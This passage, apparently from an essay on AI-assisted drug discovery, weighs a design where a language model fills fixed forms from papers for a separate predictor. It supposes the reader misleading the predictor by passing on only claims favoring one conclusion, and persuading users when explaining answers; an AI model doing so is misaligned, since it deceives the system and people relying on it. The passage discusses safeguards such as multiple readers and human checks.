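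The separate reader could find details that no curator had recorded, such as the result that led Robin to its first successful drug, Y-27632. It would fill in a fixed form with the drug, the type of cell, the size of the effect, the number of samples and the method. The form could also include a code for each laboratory and a rating of how confident the authors were. A predictor trained without language couldn't use sentences, so the form would have to identify drugs and genes the same way the predictor's data does.

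This design would probably be the most useful of the three, but it is the hardest to make safe. The reader could misread a paper or leave out the limits on a finding, as language models often do in summaries. It would also know a great deal about people. A fixed form would keep the reader from using persuasive language, but it could still mislead the predictor by passing on only the true claims that favored one conclusion. Selective citation had this effect in the muscle disease literature without anyone having to invent a result.

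Developers could reduce the risk by running several readers built from different models and having people check a sample of the forms against the original papers. They would also need to decide who explains the final answer. If users ask the reader to explain it, they will be relying on the part of the system best equipped to persuade them. Human experts could explain it instead, but they would need time to read the papers.
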